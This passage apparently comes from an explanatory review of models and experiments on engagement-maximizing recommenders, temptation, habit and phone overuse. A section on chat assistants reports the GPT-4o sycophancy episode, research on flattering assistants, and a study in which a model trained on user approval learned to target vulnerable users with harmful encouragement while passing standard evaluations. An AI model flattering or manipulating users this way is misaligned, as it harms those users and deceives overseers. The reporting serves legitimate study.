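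Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors also suggest that a platform has become more moreish, because people whose time is worth more leave first as sessions lengthen. A user with W = 1.5 stays away once sessions exceed ten items, while a user with W = 1 still has a utility of 5 at that length. Cornell's announcement of the research, carried by Newswise, says companies may benefit from pursuing long-term satisfaction, since people may spend less time on the platform but fewer may quit entirely. A later section considers whether return visits are a reliable signal.

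### Breaks as items in the feed

Some platforms let users add reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as another item, with low moreishness, low value and high span. Its span is high because seeing it doesn't satisfy a user's appetite for videos. The effect of adding reminders then follows from the rule for mixing genres.

Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that takes as long as the others and has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. In a feed with p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and v = 3, the reminders lower p to 0.81, raise q to 0.82 and lower v to 2.7. The average session shrinks from 14 items to 9.8, counting the reminders, and utility rises from 1 to 5.2. In a feed with the same q and v but no moreishness, the same reminders lower utility from 10 to 9.4, because they only take up time.

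Breaks can also serve as a test. If many people leave straight after a reminder, they were probably there on impulse. If more people choose to add reminders while the platform is optimizing for engagement, the optimization is probably making them worse off. Autoplay should have the opposite effect to breaks because it makes the reflective system less likely to regain control. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

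Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, have a different theory of why breaks help. They model the user as one self rather than two, with a rate of visiting and a stock of interest. Good recommendations bring her back sooner, frequent visits use up her interest, and her interest recovers while she rests. They use ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with visits as the predator and interest as the prey. In the steady state, breaks make her visit more often if the pull of good recommendations is more than twice the rate at which her visiting would otherwise die away.

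A company that cared only about engagement would have reason to offer breaks to the user in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model breaks mostly reduce the time the company can sell. However, the engagement Saig and Rosenfeld maximize includes visits that end in a break reminder, so a user could open the app more often and still watch less. They tested their method on simulated users built from two real datasets, so their results can't show which theory describes people better.

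A field experiment shows that the effect of a reminder depends heavily on what it contains. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which ran between 1 and 5 am and used short videos of celebrities urging people to rest. The platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

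Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Users' reactions to the reminders revealed their demand for it, and the system then recommended more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, reminders have low moreishness, which may well not be true of celebrity videos. Their model also keeps the rest of the feed fixed, while a real recommender learns from how people respond to the reminder. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between content and users' preferences, but they infer those preferences from engagement. Under the two-system model, people who watch more celebrity videos at 3 am may value them more or may just find them harder to stop watching. A platform that wants reminders to work should probably make them dull and keep the responses to them out of its training data.

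### How many choices to offer

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to platforms where the user picks the next item from a set of previews. Having to choose interrupts the impulse from the previous item, but the previews can set off a new one. The user looks through d options in random order and takes the first that appeals to her impulsive system. If none does, her reflective system picks the most valuable option or leaves.

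More options give the reflective system a better best choice, but they also make it less likely that this system does the choosing. If each preview has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an impulsive choice, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five previews, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. Better choices and extra impulsive ones both raise engagement, so a platform that sets the number of previews to maximize session length will tend to offer more than is best for her. YouTube with autoplay on is worse in this respect, because the next video starts without a choice and the thumbnails are still shown.

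A platform that maximizes engagement can also offer too few choices. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the user wants exactly one item, her time is worth 1, each preview has a 1 per cent chance of catching her, and each item is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 with equal probability. With one option, she always takes it, since even the poorer item is worth slightly more than the time and the small risk of an overrun. With two, the risk of an overrun is greater, so she leaves unless at least one is the better item. Her consumption falls from 1.01 items per visit to 0.77, but her utility rises slightly because she more often finds the better item. The platform would therefore show her one option, though two would be better for her. The gain is tiny, but it shows that fewer choices are not always better for the user. In this extension, the impulsive system takes whatever catches it first.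 The next section covers models in which temptation affects the choice between items.

### If she misjudges the feed

The user in the basic model is sophisticated, meaning that she knows what a visit is worth to her on average, though she needn't know p, q or v. She stops visiting as soon as visits do her more harm than good, so the worst a platform can do is reduce her gain to zero.

A naive user has no such protection. Suppose she believes she can stop whenever she likes, and so takes p to be 0. She expects a gain of 10 from every visit, whatever the real p, and never quits the platform. At p = 0.95 she watches 24 items on average and her welfare is −9; at p = 0.99 she watches 104 and her welfare is −89. A platform that maximizes engagement therefore has no reason to stop raising p. A partly naive user who expects only half of her true overrun does quit as p rises, but only once sessions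 average 25 items and each visit leaves her 10 worse off.

Naivety would also spoil some of the tests described above. Visitor numbers don't fall if people don't notice that visits are bad for them, and people who expect to stop on time don't ask for reminders. Surveys after the visit are more reliable because people are describing something that has already happened.

Naive users might learn from experience. Someone who regrets thirty evenings in a row has good evidence that she will regret the next one, but she may blame each on a bad day. Even a sophisticated user can end up worse off, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a friend's link can take her into a feed before her reflective system has a chance to decide against it.

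### If temptation outlasts the clip

The model treats each item as a fresh draw, so being caught by one clip doesn't change a user's chance of being caught by the next. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes findings by the Princeton economist Renjie Bao that contradict this. Bao studied a US platform for dramas cut into one-minute episodes, and used the credit that paying users bought to estimate how much they planned to watch. They watched 82.1 per cent more than that. He estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, far longer than an episode, so each new episode renews a temptation that hasn't worn off.

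This changes what the model implies about short videos. Short clips give the reflective system more chances to end a session, but those chances help little if the pull of one clip lasts through the next ten. If every item had the same p of 0.9, the average overrun would be nine minutes with one-minute clips and ninety minutes with ten-minute videos, so short clips would look safer. Bao's simulations instead support larger units, along with default limits and breaks. If his estimate of how long temptation lasts is right, a reminder that scrolls past in a few seconds is probably too short a break.

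Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that independent items and unchanging content are simplifications. The user in their model also stays the same from one visit to the next. Moreishness describes the pull of the next item, and the model has no equivalent of Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption. If a habit does build up, a platform that raises p today may also raise it for next month.

### If the platform doesn't mean well

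Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning platform to show that good intentions aren't enough. A platform that only wants more viewing time would make the same choices, so the results apply to it too. But it would have less interest in correcting those choices, because surveys showing that users watch longer than they want are useful only to a company willing to shorten their sessions. *Addictive Platforms* studies companies that can deliberately make a service less valuable to join and harder to stop using.

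Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, show that a user can end up with no net gain even if she is fully rational. Their user wants information for a decision, such as which of two equally likely options is right. She gains 1 if she chooses correctly, loses 1 if she doesn't, and loses 2 per unit of time she waits. If she could choose what to see, her expected gain would be 0.24. The platform instead gives her items that are relevant less often but more conclusive when they are. In one version her expected gain is only 0.02, and she stays because guessing would give her 0. The platform can reduce her expected gain to 0 by making the useful items even rarer, and she then spends more time waiting.

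Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can show her anything, and they find that she may keep some of the benefit when the platform's options are more limited. Still, their result means that heavy use with little benefit isn't proof of a self-control problem. The user in their model makes no mistake that a time limit could correct, and she wouldn't want one. A researcher could find out which model describes a platform's users by checking whether they watch more than they planned to, as Bao did.

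### Whether the overrun is worth nothing

Because Kleinberg and colleagues judge a visit by the reflective system alone, they count the overrun as worth nothing, however much the user enjoys it. If each item in the overrun instead gave her a pleasure that ought to count for 0.5, her utility at p = 0.9 would be 10 − 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth as much as her time elsewhere, a longer overrun would leave her no worse off, and if it were worth more, longer sessions would be better for her.

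The answer also depends on W, which the platform can't observe. The example sets W at 1, a third of the value of an item she wants. That may be too low for someone who would otherwise be asleep, but W might be only 0.2 for someone who would otherwise lie awake worrying. In that case, the feed with p = 0.9 would leave her 12.2 better off, with the overrun still counted as worthless.

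## How a system trained on clicks comes to exploit temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues mainly study how long people keep watching. On YouTube or Netflix, people also choose what to watch, and an item can harm them just by appearing next to a better one. Anwar and colleagues model this choice. They think their model fits X or Instagram less well, because posts there take so little time to read that people consume almost every one they are shown.

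### A score that mixes value and pull

In the model, each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, u, is what she gets from having consumed it, and its temptation, v, is its pull at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = L × u + (1 − L) × v

L is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment counts when the user chooses. If L is 1, she always picks what is best for her, and revealed preference is accurate. Her options always include one outside the platform, which is scored the same way. Here are some invented values for a user with L = 0.25.

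| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Gambling online (outside) | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Revising for an exam (outside) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppose she would otherwise be gambling. If the platform recommends only the lecture, she gambles and gets 1. If it recommends only the popular science video, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the video and the clip, she watches the clip and gets 2. Adding the clip leaves her 4 worse off, whereas in standard models an extra recommendation can't hurt because the user can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that this loss has no upper limit, because an item can be arbitrarily bad for her and still tempt her into choosing it.

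One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. They also cite Luis von Ahn, the creator of Duolingo, who argues that language lessons have to be as addictive as social media because they compete with the other apps on the phone. In the model's terms, he is raising v on something with a high u.

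The popular science video is good for her only because the alternative is gambling. If she would otherwise be revising, the video draws her away and leaves her 3 worse off, and the clip leaves her 7 worse off. The platform then does best to recommend the lecture, which she ignores, or nothing.

Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this one assumes that an option she turns down costs her nothing.

### What the clicks teach

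A system trained on clicks starts with no data on this user, so it has to experiment. Suppose it shows her a different list on each of seven evenings when she would otherwise gamble, covering every combination of the lecture, the popular science video and the clip. Each item appears on four of the seven lists. She picks the clip all four times. She picks the popular science video the two times it appears without the clip. She never picks the lecture, and on the evening when it is the only recommendation, she gambles instead. Her average enrichment over the week is 3.

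The system then fits scores to her choices and ranks the clip first, the video second and the lecture last. This is the correct order of her choice scores, so more data would only make the scores more precise. The system recommends the clip first. In the model she can consume each item only once, so it next recommends the remaining item with the highest choice score, which on a large platform is probably another clip.

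An evening with the clip gives her 2, less than she averaged while the system was choosing lists blindly. Yet she now watches something every evening, up from six in seven, even though nothing in the training refers to temptation.

If she had been revising on those evenings instead of gambling, her clicks would have been the same. Watching the clip leaves her 1 better off than gambling and 7 worse off than revising, but the platform's data show only that she watched it.

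The clip scores higher because her L is low. The popular science video scores higher for any L above one third. A user with L = 0.5 scores the video 6 and the clip 5, so her clicks would lead the system to recommend the video, which is worth three times as much to her.

Anwar and colleagues add that a platform has to show a user varied items to learn what she likes, but the more items she sees, the more likely it is that one of them will crowd out something better.

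### Recommending for what she will consume

Anwar and colleagues would instead have the platform maximize the total enrichment a user gets from what she actually consumes, on the platform or off it. For each item, it would calculate

expected enrichment = P(she picks it) × u + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of what she does instead

and recommend the item with the highest result. Suppose the user would gamble on half of her evenings and revise on the other half, and the platform can't tell which evening it is. She always ignores the lecture, so recommending it gives her (1 + 9)/2 = 5 on average. The popular science video gives her 6 every time, and the clip gives her 2. The platform should recommend the video, unless she would gamble on fewer than three evenings in eight, in which case the lecture is better.

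In this model, the platform cannot offer the ideal item, one that would draw her away from gambling but not from revising. Gambling has a higher choice score than revising, so any item that scores higher than gambling also scores higher than revising.

The rule is greedy: it picks the best item for the present round without planning ahead. Anwar and colleagues prove that it is also the best strategy over a whole series of rounds, even though each item can be used only once. The platform gains nothing by saving a good item for a round when the user's outside option is especially bad, because it doesn't know the outside option in advance and an item she turns down is still available later. The proof assumes that the platform knows every user's u, v and L and how likely each outside option is, and that none of these change as she watches, so it doesn't cover a user who develops a taste for clips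 by watching them, as in Becker and Murphy's model of habit.

If a student ought to be revising, the rule is to show her boring content until she leaves. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting new users choose between their system and one based on engagement. They expect everyone to choose theirs, because it serves the self that makes the choice. Sophisticated users may do so, but a naive user would expect the engagement system to serve her just as well.

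### Separating value from pull

The platform can't observe u or v. Anwar and colleagues propose estimating them by combining clicks with ratings. They assume that ratings, like choices, mix enrichment and temptation, but that enrichment weighs more in ratings because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in the user's ratings. She would rate the clip 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5. If the platform has worked out the clip's choice score and knows both weights, it has two equations:

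- 0.25u + 0.75v = 6.5 (from her choices)
- 0.75u + 0.25v = 3.5 (from her rating)

Adding the two equations gives u + v = 10. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.5u − 0.5v = −3, so u − v = −6. So the clip's enrichment is 2 and its temptation is 8, which are the values in the table.

The method works less well if people rate things in much the same frame of mind as they choose them. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.35 in her ratings, and she rates the clip half a point too high because she is in a good mood. The clip's enrichment is 2, but the platform would estimate it at 5.75, almost as high as the popular science video's. With a weight of 0.75, the same error would raise the estimate only to 2.75. If enrichment had the same weight in her ratings as in her clicks, the platform would learn nothing from her ratings that it couldn't learn from her clicks.

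The platform also has to know the weights. If it wrongly assumed that her ratings reflected enrichment alone, it would put the clip's u at 3.5 and its v at 7.5, and these values fit the data just as well as the true ones. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with the other quantities. They describe each user and item by a few hidden numbers, and adjust these until the model predicts people's ratings and scores the options they chose above those they passed over. The results therefore depend partly on the structure they assume for the model.

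The platform also needs to know about outside options, but it can see only when someone leaves, not what she does next. Anwar and colleagues therefore assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, which the platform estimates from its records. They suggest using short surveys to learn how enriching people's other activities are.

### Tests on simulated users

Anwar and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, with 100 outside options. Most users gave enrichment a weight near 0.25 when choosing items and near 0.75 when rating them. Each user had 25 rounds of 15 random recommendations, then 50 rounds of 15 recommendations from one of five systems. One system used the new rule, and the other four ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks.

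The new rule gave users the most enrichment whether the outside options were better or worse than the platform's items, even when it had to estimate u and v from past behaviour. When the outside options were worse, the systems based on clicks and on temptation beat those based on ratings and on enrichment because they kept people away from something worse, which is a point in favour of engagement. When the outside options were better, the usual systems based on ratings or clicks mostly did harm by drawing people away from them.

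These results are weaker evidence than they look. The simulated users choose exactly according to the model, and the theorem already proves that a rule of this kind is best for such users. The estimation is a more demanding test, but it also assumes the model is right. Anwar and colleagues repeated the simulation with a lopsided distribution of items but left the outside options unchanged. The theorem also treats a list as equivalent to its most tempting item, so a system that shows 15 good items at once may still lead the user to the wrong one.

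Anwar and colleagues also used data from MovieLens, a site where people rate films. The data hold 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users but don't record which films anyone was offered or turned down, so they simulated this part. They took 25 ratings from each sampled user, treated each as a choice, and worked out what a recommender based on ratings would have shown at the time. They counted any film the user had rated outside this sample as an outside option. They assumed that the ratings were free of temptation, since people visit MovieLens to rate films, not to watch them. They then estimated how tempting each film was, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 more rounds. The new rule again beat recommenders, both those based on ratings and those based on clicks.

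No real user saw any of these recommendations. The timestamps show when people entered their ratings, which may be long after they watched the films. The only outside options are other films, so the test leaves out sleep, work and everything else that makes outside options important in the model.

It is also unclear how much of the estimated temptation reflects self-control problems, because the estimate includes anything that makes people's choices differ from their ratings, such as a film's length, what their friends wanted to see, or how tired they were. Someone who picks a 90-minute comedy over *Lawrence of Arabia* after a long day may have no trouble with self-control.

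### Products that look better than they are

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) study users who are mistaken about what they are getting, unlike tempted users, who watch a clip even though they know it isn't worth much. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, of either high quality (worth 1) or low quality (worth 0), and she learns about each product by using it. Low-quality products eventually disappoint her, but some are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults at first. The paper's examples include mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early on.

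Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss lasts a very long time. The user starts out thinking a product has a 50% chance of being good, and the platform charges her exactly what she thinks it is worth, 0.50. If nothing goes wrong, she becomes more confident, and the price rises towards 0.67 but no further, because she knows some bad products are glossy. If the platform knows no more than she does, she gets what she pays for on average.

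Suppose the platform has learned from the behaviour of similar users which products will look glossy to her. A glossy product won't disappoint her, so the platform can be sure its price will rise to 0.67, although the product is worth nothing. A product without gloss has a one in three chance of being bad, and if it is, she will find out and stop paying for it. The platform therefore earns more from the glossy product and offers her that one.

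The same knowledge helps her if the gloss wears off quickly. A glossy product then soon disappoints her, so the platform avoids it and offers her products with a two in three chance of being good, instead of the one in two she would otherwise get. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra data always raise its profits, but leave users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it lasts.

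A wider choice of products can make users worse off when products stay glossy for a long time. In the example, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to offer is 58 per cent with three products and 94 per cent with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products lowers users' welfare if users have similar expectations of all of them and there are already enough to choose from.

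This depends on users not realizing how much the platform knows. If the user treated any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its extra information. Like the naive user in the two-system model, she is harmed by a mistaken belief, but hers is about the platform rather than herself. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest telling people more about how companies use their data, limiting data collection, and helping new competitors. They offer no evidence on how long gloss lasts on real platforms, and that duration determines whether the data help or hurt users.

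In practice, gloss and temptation overlap. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* lists behavioural biases that make people temporarily overestimate a product as a source of gloss, and in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi gives impulse buying as an example of behaviour platforms can predict and exploit. But the two need different remedies. Someone who watched a clip on impulse can give it a low rating straight afterwards, whereas someone taken in by a glossy product will rate it highly until the gloss wears off, so her early ratings would mislead a platform that was trying to act in her interest.

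### Chat assistants trained on approval

Companies can train chat assistants on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that it had added a training signal based on these ratings, which together with other changes had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side readily or didn't. People who got the flattering assistant rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again, but were 10 per cent less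 willing to repair the conflict. If thumbs-up ratings reward flattery in this way, we can't assume that they reflect enrichment any better than clicks do.

The pattern is not universal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, which makes chat assistants, examined three sets of human judgements that developers can use for training. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. In a set that recruited people from five countries to capture a range of values, people preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases, by 2.3 points. The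 way a company collects judgements may therefore matter as much as whether it collects them.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model on approval from simulated users. In conversations modelled on therapy, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference from the original model. The experiment shows that a system trained on approval can learn which users to exploit without being told to, but because language models played all the users, it can't show how often real people give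 such feedback.

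## Field evidence that people use digital media more than they want to

A system that learns from clicks or approval does the most harm when users often act against their own plans, but the models don't show how often this happens. Surveys suggest it is common. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools that help people use their devices less, cites a survey in which 64 per cent of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60 per cent wanted to change their habits. But complaining is easy, and the man who says he wants documentaries and watches cooking clips would probably complain too. Better evidence comes from what people do when they can restrict their own later use or are paid to cut down.

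### Two thousand phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, describe an experiment they ran in the United States between March and July 2020. They use "addiction" to mean habit combined with a lack of self-control, not a medical diagnosis. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, they note that the manual American psychiatrists use to classify disorders includes gambling but not social media.

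The researchers recruited adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that mentioned neither phones nor social media. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who finished the study. They spent 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, the six apps whose use the researchers tried to reduce. Because these include browsers, the results cover more than recommender feeds.

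At the start of the study, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount and 0.5 per cent said they used them too little. The rest said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34 per cent.

The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently, so some people got both. A quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use of the six apps over 20 days, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. In the other treatment, 60 per cent of participants got a Phone Dashboard feature that let them set daily time limits for each app.

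### After the payments stopped

| Weeks of the study | Bonus | Change in daily use, compared with people without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
| 7–9 | In force | −56 minutes (39 per cent) |
| 10–12 | Over | −19 minutes |
| 13–15 | Over | −12 minutes |

If people's use depended only on how appealing the apps were that day and what using them cost, it would have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended. It stayed lower for at least six weeks, so using the apps less in one month reduced use in the next. That is what Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption predicts, and Allcott and colleagues use a version of it:

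next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

The table gives an estimate of ρ (rho), the share of the stock that survives each three-week period. The 12-minute drop at the end comes partly from the remaining effect of the paid weeks and partly from people having used the apps 19 minutes less in the weeks after them. Separating the two effects gives a ρ of about 0.3, so the habit loses about 70 per cent of its strength every three weeks. The researchers note that the stock may represent several things, such as people learning that they didn't miss the apps and then gradually forgetting it, or losing touch with friends online.

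In Becker and Murphy's model, users also form habits, but as part of a consistent plan. Someone with such a plan should have started cutting down before the bonus began, because a weaker habit would have made the paid weeks easier. The researchers estimate that a fully forward-looking person would have used the apps 16 minutes a day less while waiting. In the second half of the wait, when this motive should have been strongest, use fell by 2 minutes a day, which could be chance.

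When asked, participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood that use is habit-forming. But they didn't act on this knowledge before the payments began. This counts against the view that heavy phone users are carrying out a consistent plan, even if smokers who cut down ahead of a tax rise were doing so.

### Limits and forecasts

Before the experiment, only 23 per cent of participants were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps. Yet 89 per cent of those given the limit feature set at least one limit strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, although nobody paid them to, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks. This is more demand for limits than we would expect if engagement were a good guide to what users want.

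Their use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The limits they chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. However, most participants could extend a limit after reaching it, either at once or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and many did. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps. Some of the overuse may therefore come from having a phone to hand rather than from any particular feed.

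The researchers also asked participants to choose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money, and carried out the choices of a few people picked at random. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits, and a fifth would give up more than $10. People who never lapse, or who are completely unaware that they do, would not give up money to keep the limits, so many participants apparently had a self-control problem and knew about it.

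Participants didn't know the full extent of their self-control problems. The researchers told people how much they had used the six apps recently, asked them to forecast their use over the following weeks, and offered $1 or $5 for a forecast within 15 minutes of their actual use. People with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use for the next three weeks by an average of 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. Sophisticated users anticipate their lapses, so they are as likely to guess too high as too low. People who guess too low in repeated surveys while their use stays steady are expecting more self-control than they have.

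A forecast error of 4 per cent is small, which weakens the worry that platforms can keep harming people who never notice. If most Facebook users are this aware of their habits, the payments they ask for to leave the platform are also more trustworthy than those naive users would ask for. But participants made their forecasts just after seeing their recent usage figures, which few people check in ordinary life.

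### From minutes to a share of use

The limits reduced app use by 16 per cent, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of app use. They derive the second figure from the first using a model in which an hour on the apps is worth more to a user at the time than when she considers it in advance. The extra amount, γ (gamma), represents temptation, which makes her use the apps for longer than she would have chosen beforehand.

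Paying people $2.50 for each hour of use they cut reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, so if the response is proportional, $2.68 an hour would reduce it by 60 minutes. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, the same effect as a charge of 24.3/60 × $2.68, or $1.09 an hour. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, temptation, γ, is $1.09 an hour. By the same conversion, the 6.1-minute error in people's forecasts of their use corresponds to $0.27 an hour, so they failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

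They then account for habit. Using the apps one minute less a day for three weeks reduces use by 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of 0.49. Each of those reductions weakens the habit further, so a lasting cut of one minute eventually grows to 1/(1 − 0.49), or nearly two minutes. Removing temptation for good would therefore cut use by about 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of 153 minutes.

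Half of that figure comes from measured behaviour and half from the model of habit, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt the second half. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

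Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People who kept extending their limits were presumably still tempted, so the limits didn't remove all temptation. Other ways of estimating γ, such as from how much people valued the bonus, gave about $1 to $3 an hour. A sixth of use looks like a cautious estimate for these participants, and a third is plausible.

The average participant in Allcott and colleagues' study would have used the six apps for about 105 minutes a day without temptation, but actually used them about 45 per cent more. On the drama platform that Renjie Bao studied, viewers watched 82 per cent more than they had planned. Serial dramas may well be harder to stop watching than a mix of phone apps, and video streaming was among the uses that participants in Allcott and colleagues' study most wanted to cut. But Bao inferred viewers' plans from the credit they bought, and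 someone who expects to binge may deliberately buy too little credit to make herself stop.

The effect also varies widely between participants. In the original paper, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The 2026 brief gives 22 per cent for the first group, which doesn't change the overall pattern. Lapses were common among these participants, which weakens the objection that changing a feed to prevent them would mostly hurt people who don't lapse.

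### Who took part, and why they set limits

The adverts reached about 3.3 million people, and 0.8 per cent of them clicked. Those who finished the study were younger, better educated and more likely to be women than American adults in general. They might also have been unusually worried about their phone use, although the adverts gave them no reason to think the study was about that. Weighting the results to match the population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure. The researchers also left out people who already used an app to limit their phone use, about 5 per cent of those who answered the first survey. These people were probably among the most aware of their problem.

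The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more. Their answers about 2019 suggest that they felt much the same about their phone use before the pandemic. Short videos have since become far more common, and the participants were 34 on average, so the same share may not hold for teenagers on TikTok.

Participants may also have set limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The survey walked them through choosing limits that matched the use they had called ideal. This guidance seems to have led more people to set limits, since 23 per cent were interested beforehand and 89 per cent set them. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. But they argue that politeness is unlikely to last 12 weeks, and that the people who set stricter limits were also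 the ones who had said they wanted to use their phones less. The limits still reduced use six weeks after the last survey, which the guidance doesn't easily explain.

### Habit in platforms' own logs

Platforms' records cover many more people than an experiment can, and nobody in them is trying to please a researcher. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted an equation based on Becker and Murphy's theory to two sets of short-video records. One covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million views, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. The equation is

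value of the next video = a × C − ½ × b × C² + w × C × T

where C measures how long the user watches the video, and T is the stock built up from the videos she has already watched in that session. A positive w means that earlier watching makes the next video more appealing. Xu and colleagues found a positive w in both sets of records, and almost no such pattern in data from the shopping site Taobao. They also found that the appeal peaked after 5 to 7 minutes and then fell as users tired.

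This is weak evidence of addiction, because the records don't show how much users valued the videos. Xu and colleagues measure value by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the user watched, so watching time is on both sides of the equation. The stock gives each video a tenth of the weight of its neighbour, so it consists almost entirely of one video. It also doesn't carry over between sessions, whereas the habit in Allcott and colleagues' experiment lasted for weeks. Users might watch more of each video as a session goes on because they are addicted, but the app may also be getting better at guessing what they like, and people who don't like the videos leave early.

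Even a perfect estimate of w would not support either side, because w would also be positive for a rational user in Becker and Murphy's theory, and the records contain no evidence of how much people had wanted to watch.

### What people gained by cutting down

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people with the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than people without it, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They concentrated more easily and were less distracted, but showed no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance.

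Experiments in which people left a service altogether had similar results. In a 2020 study by Allcott and other colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks spent 60 fewer minutes a day on it, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2026 brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put this gain at roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological help such as therapy or self-help courses. Allcott and colleagues also list the 2020 study among those in which a temporary change had lasting effects on behaviour. In the later study around the 2020 election, keeping people off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks raised a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

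Most Facebook users want to be paid to deactivate their accounts, yet people who deactivated reported being slightly better off on average. This is weak evidence that people overvalue these services. Deactivation removes the use people want along with the use they don't, so the small average gain is a poor measure of how bad the unwanted use was. Someone who loses 105 minutes she wanted and 48 she didn't may feel no better overall, even if losing only the 48 would have helped her a lot.

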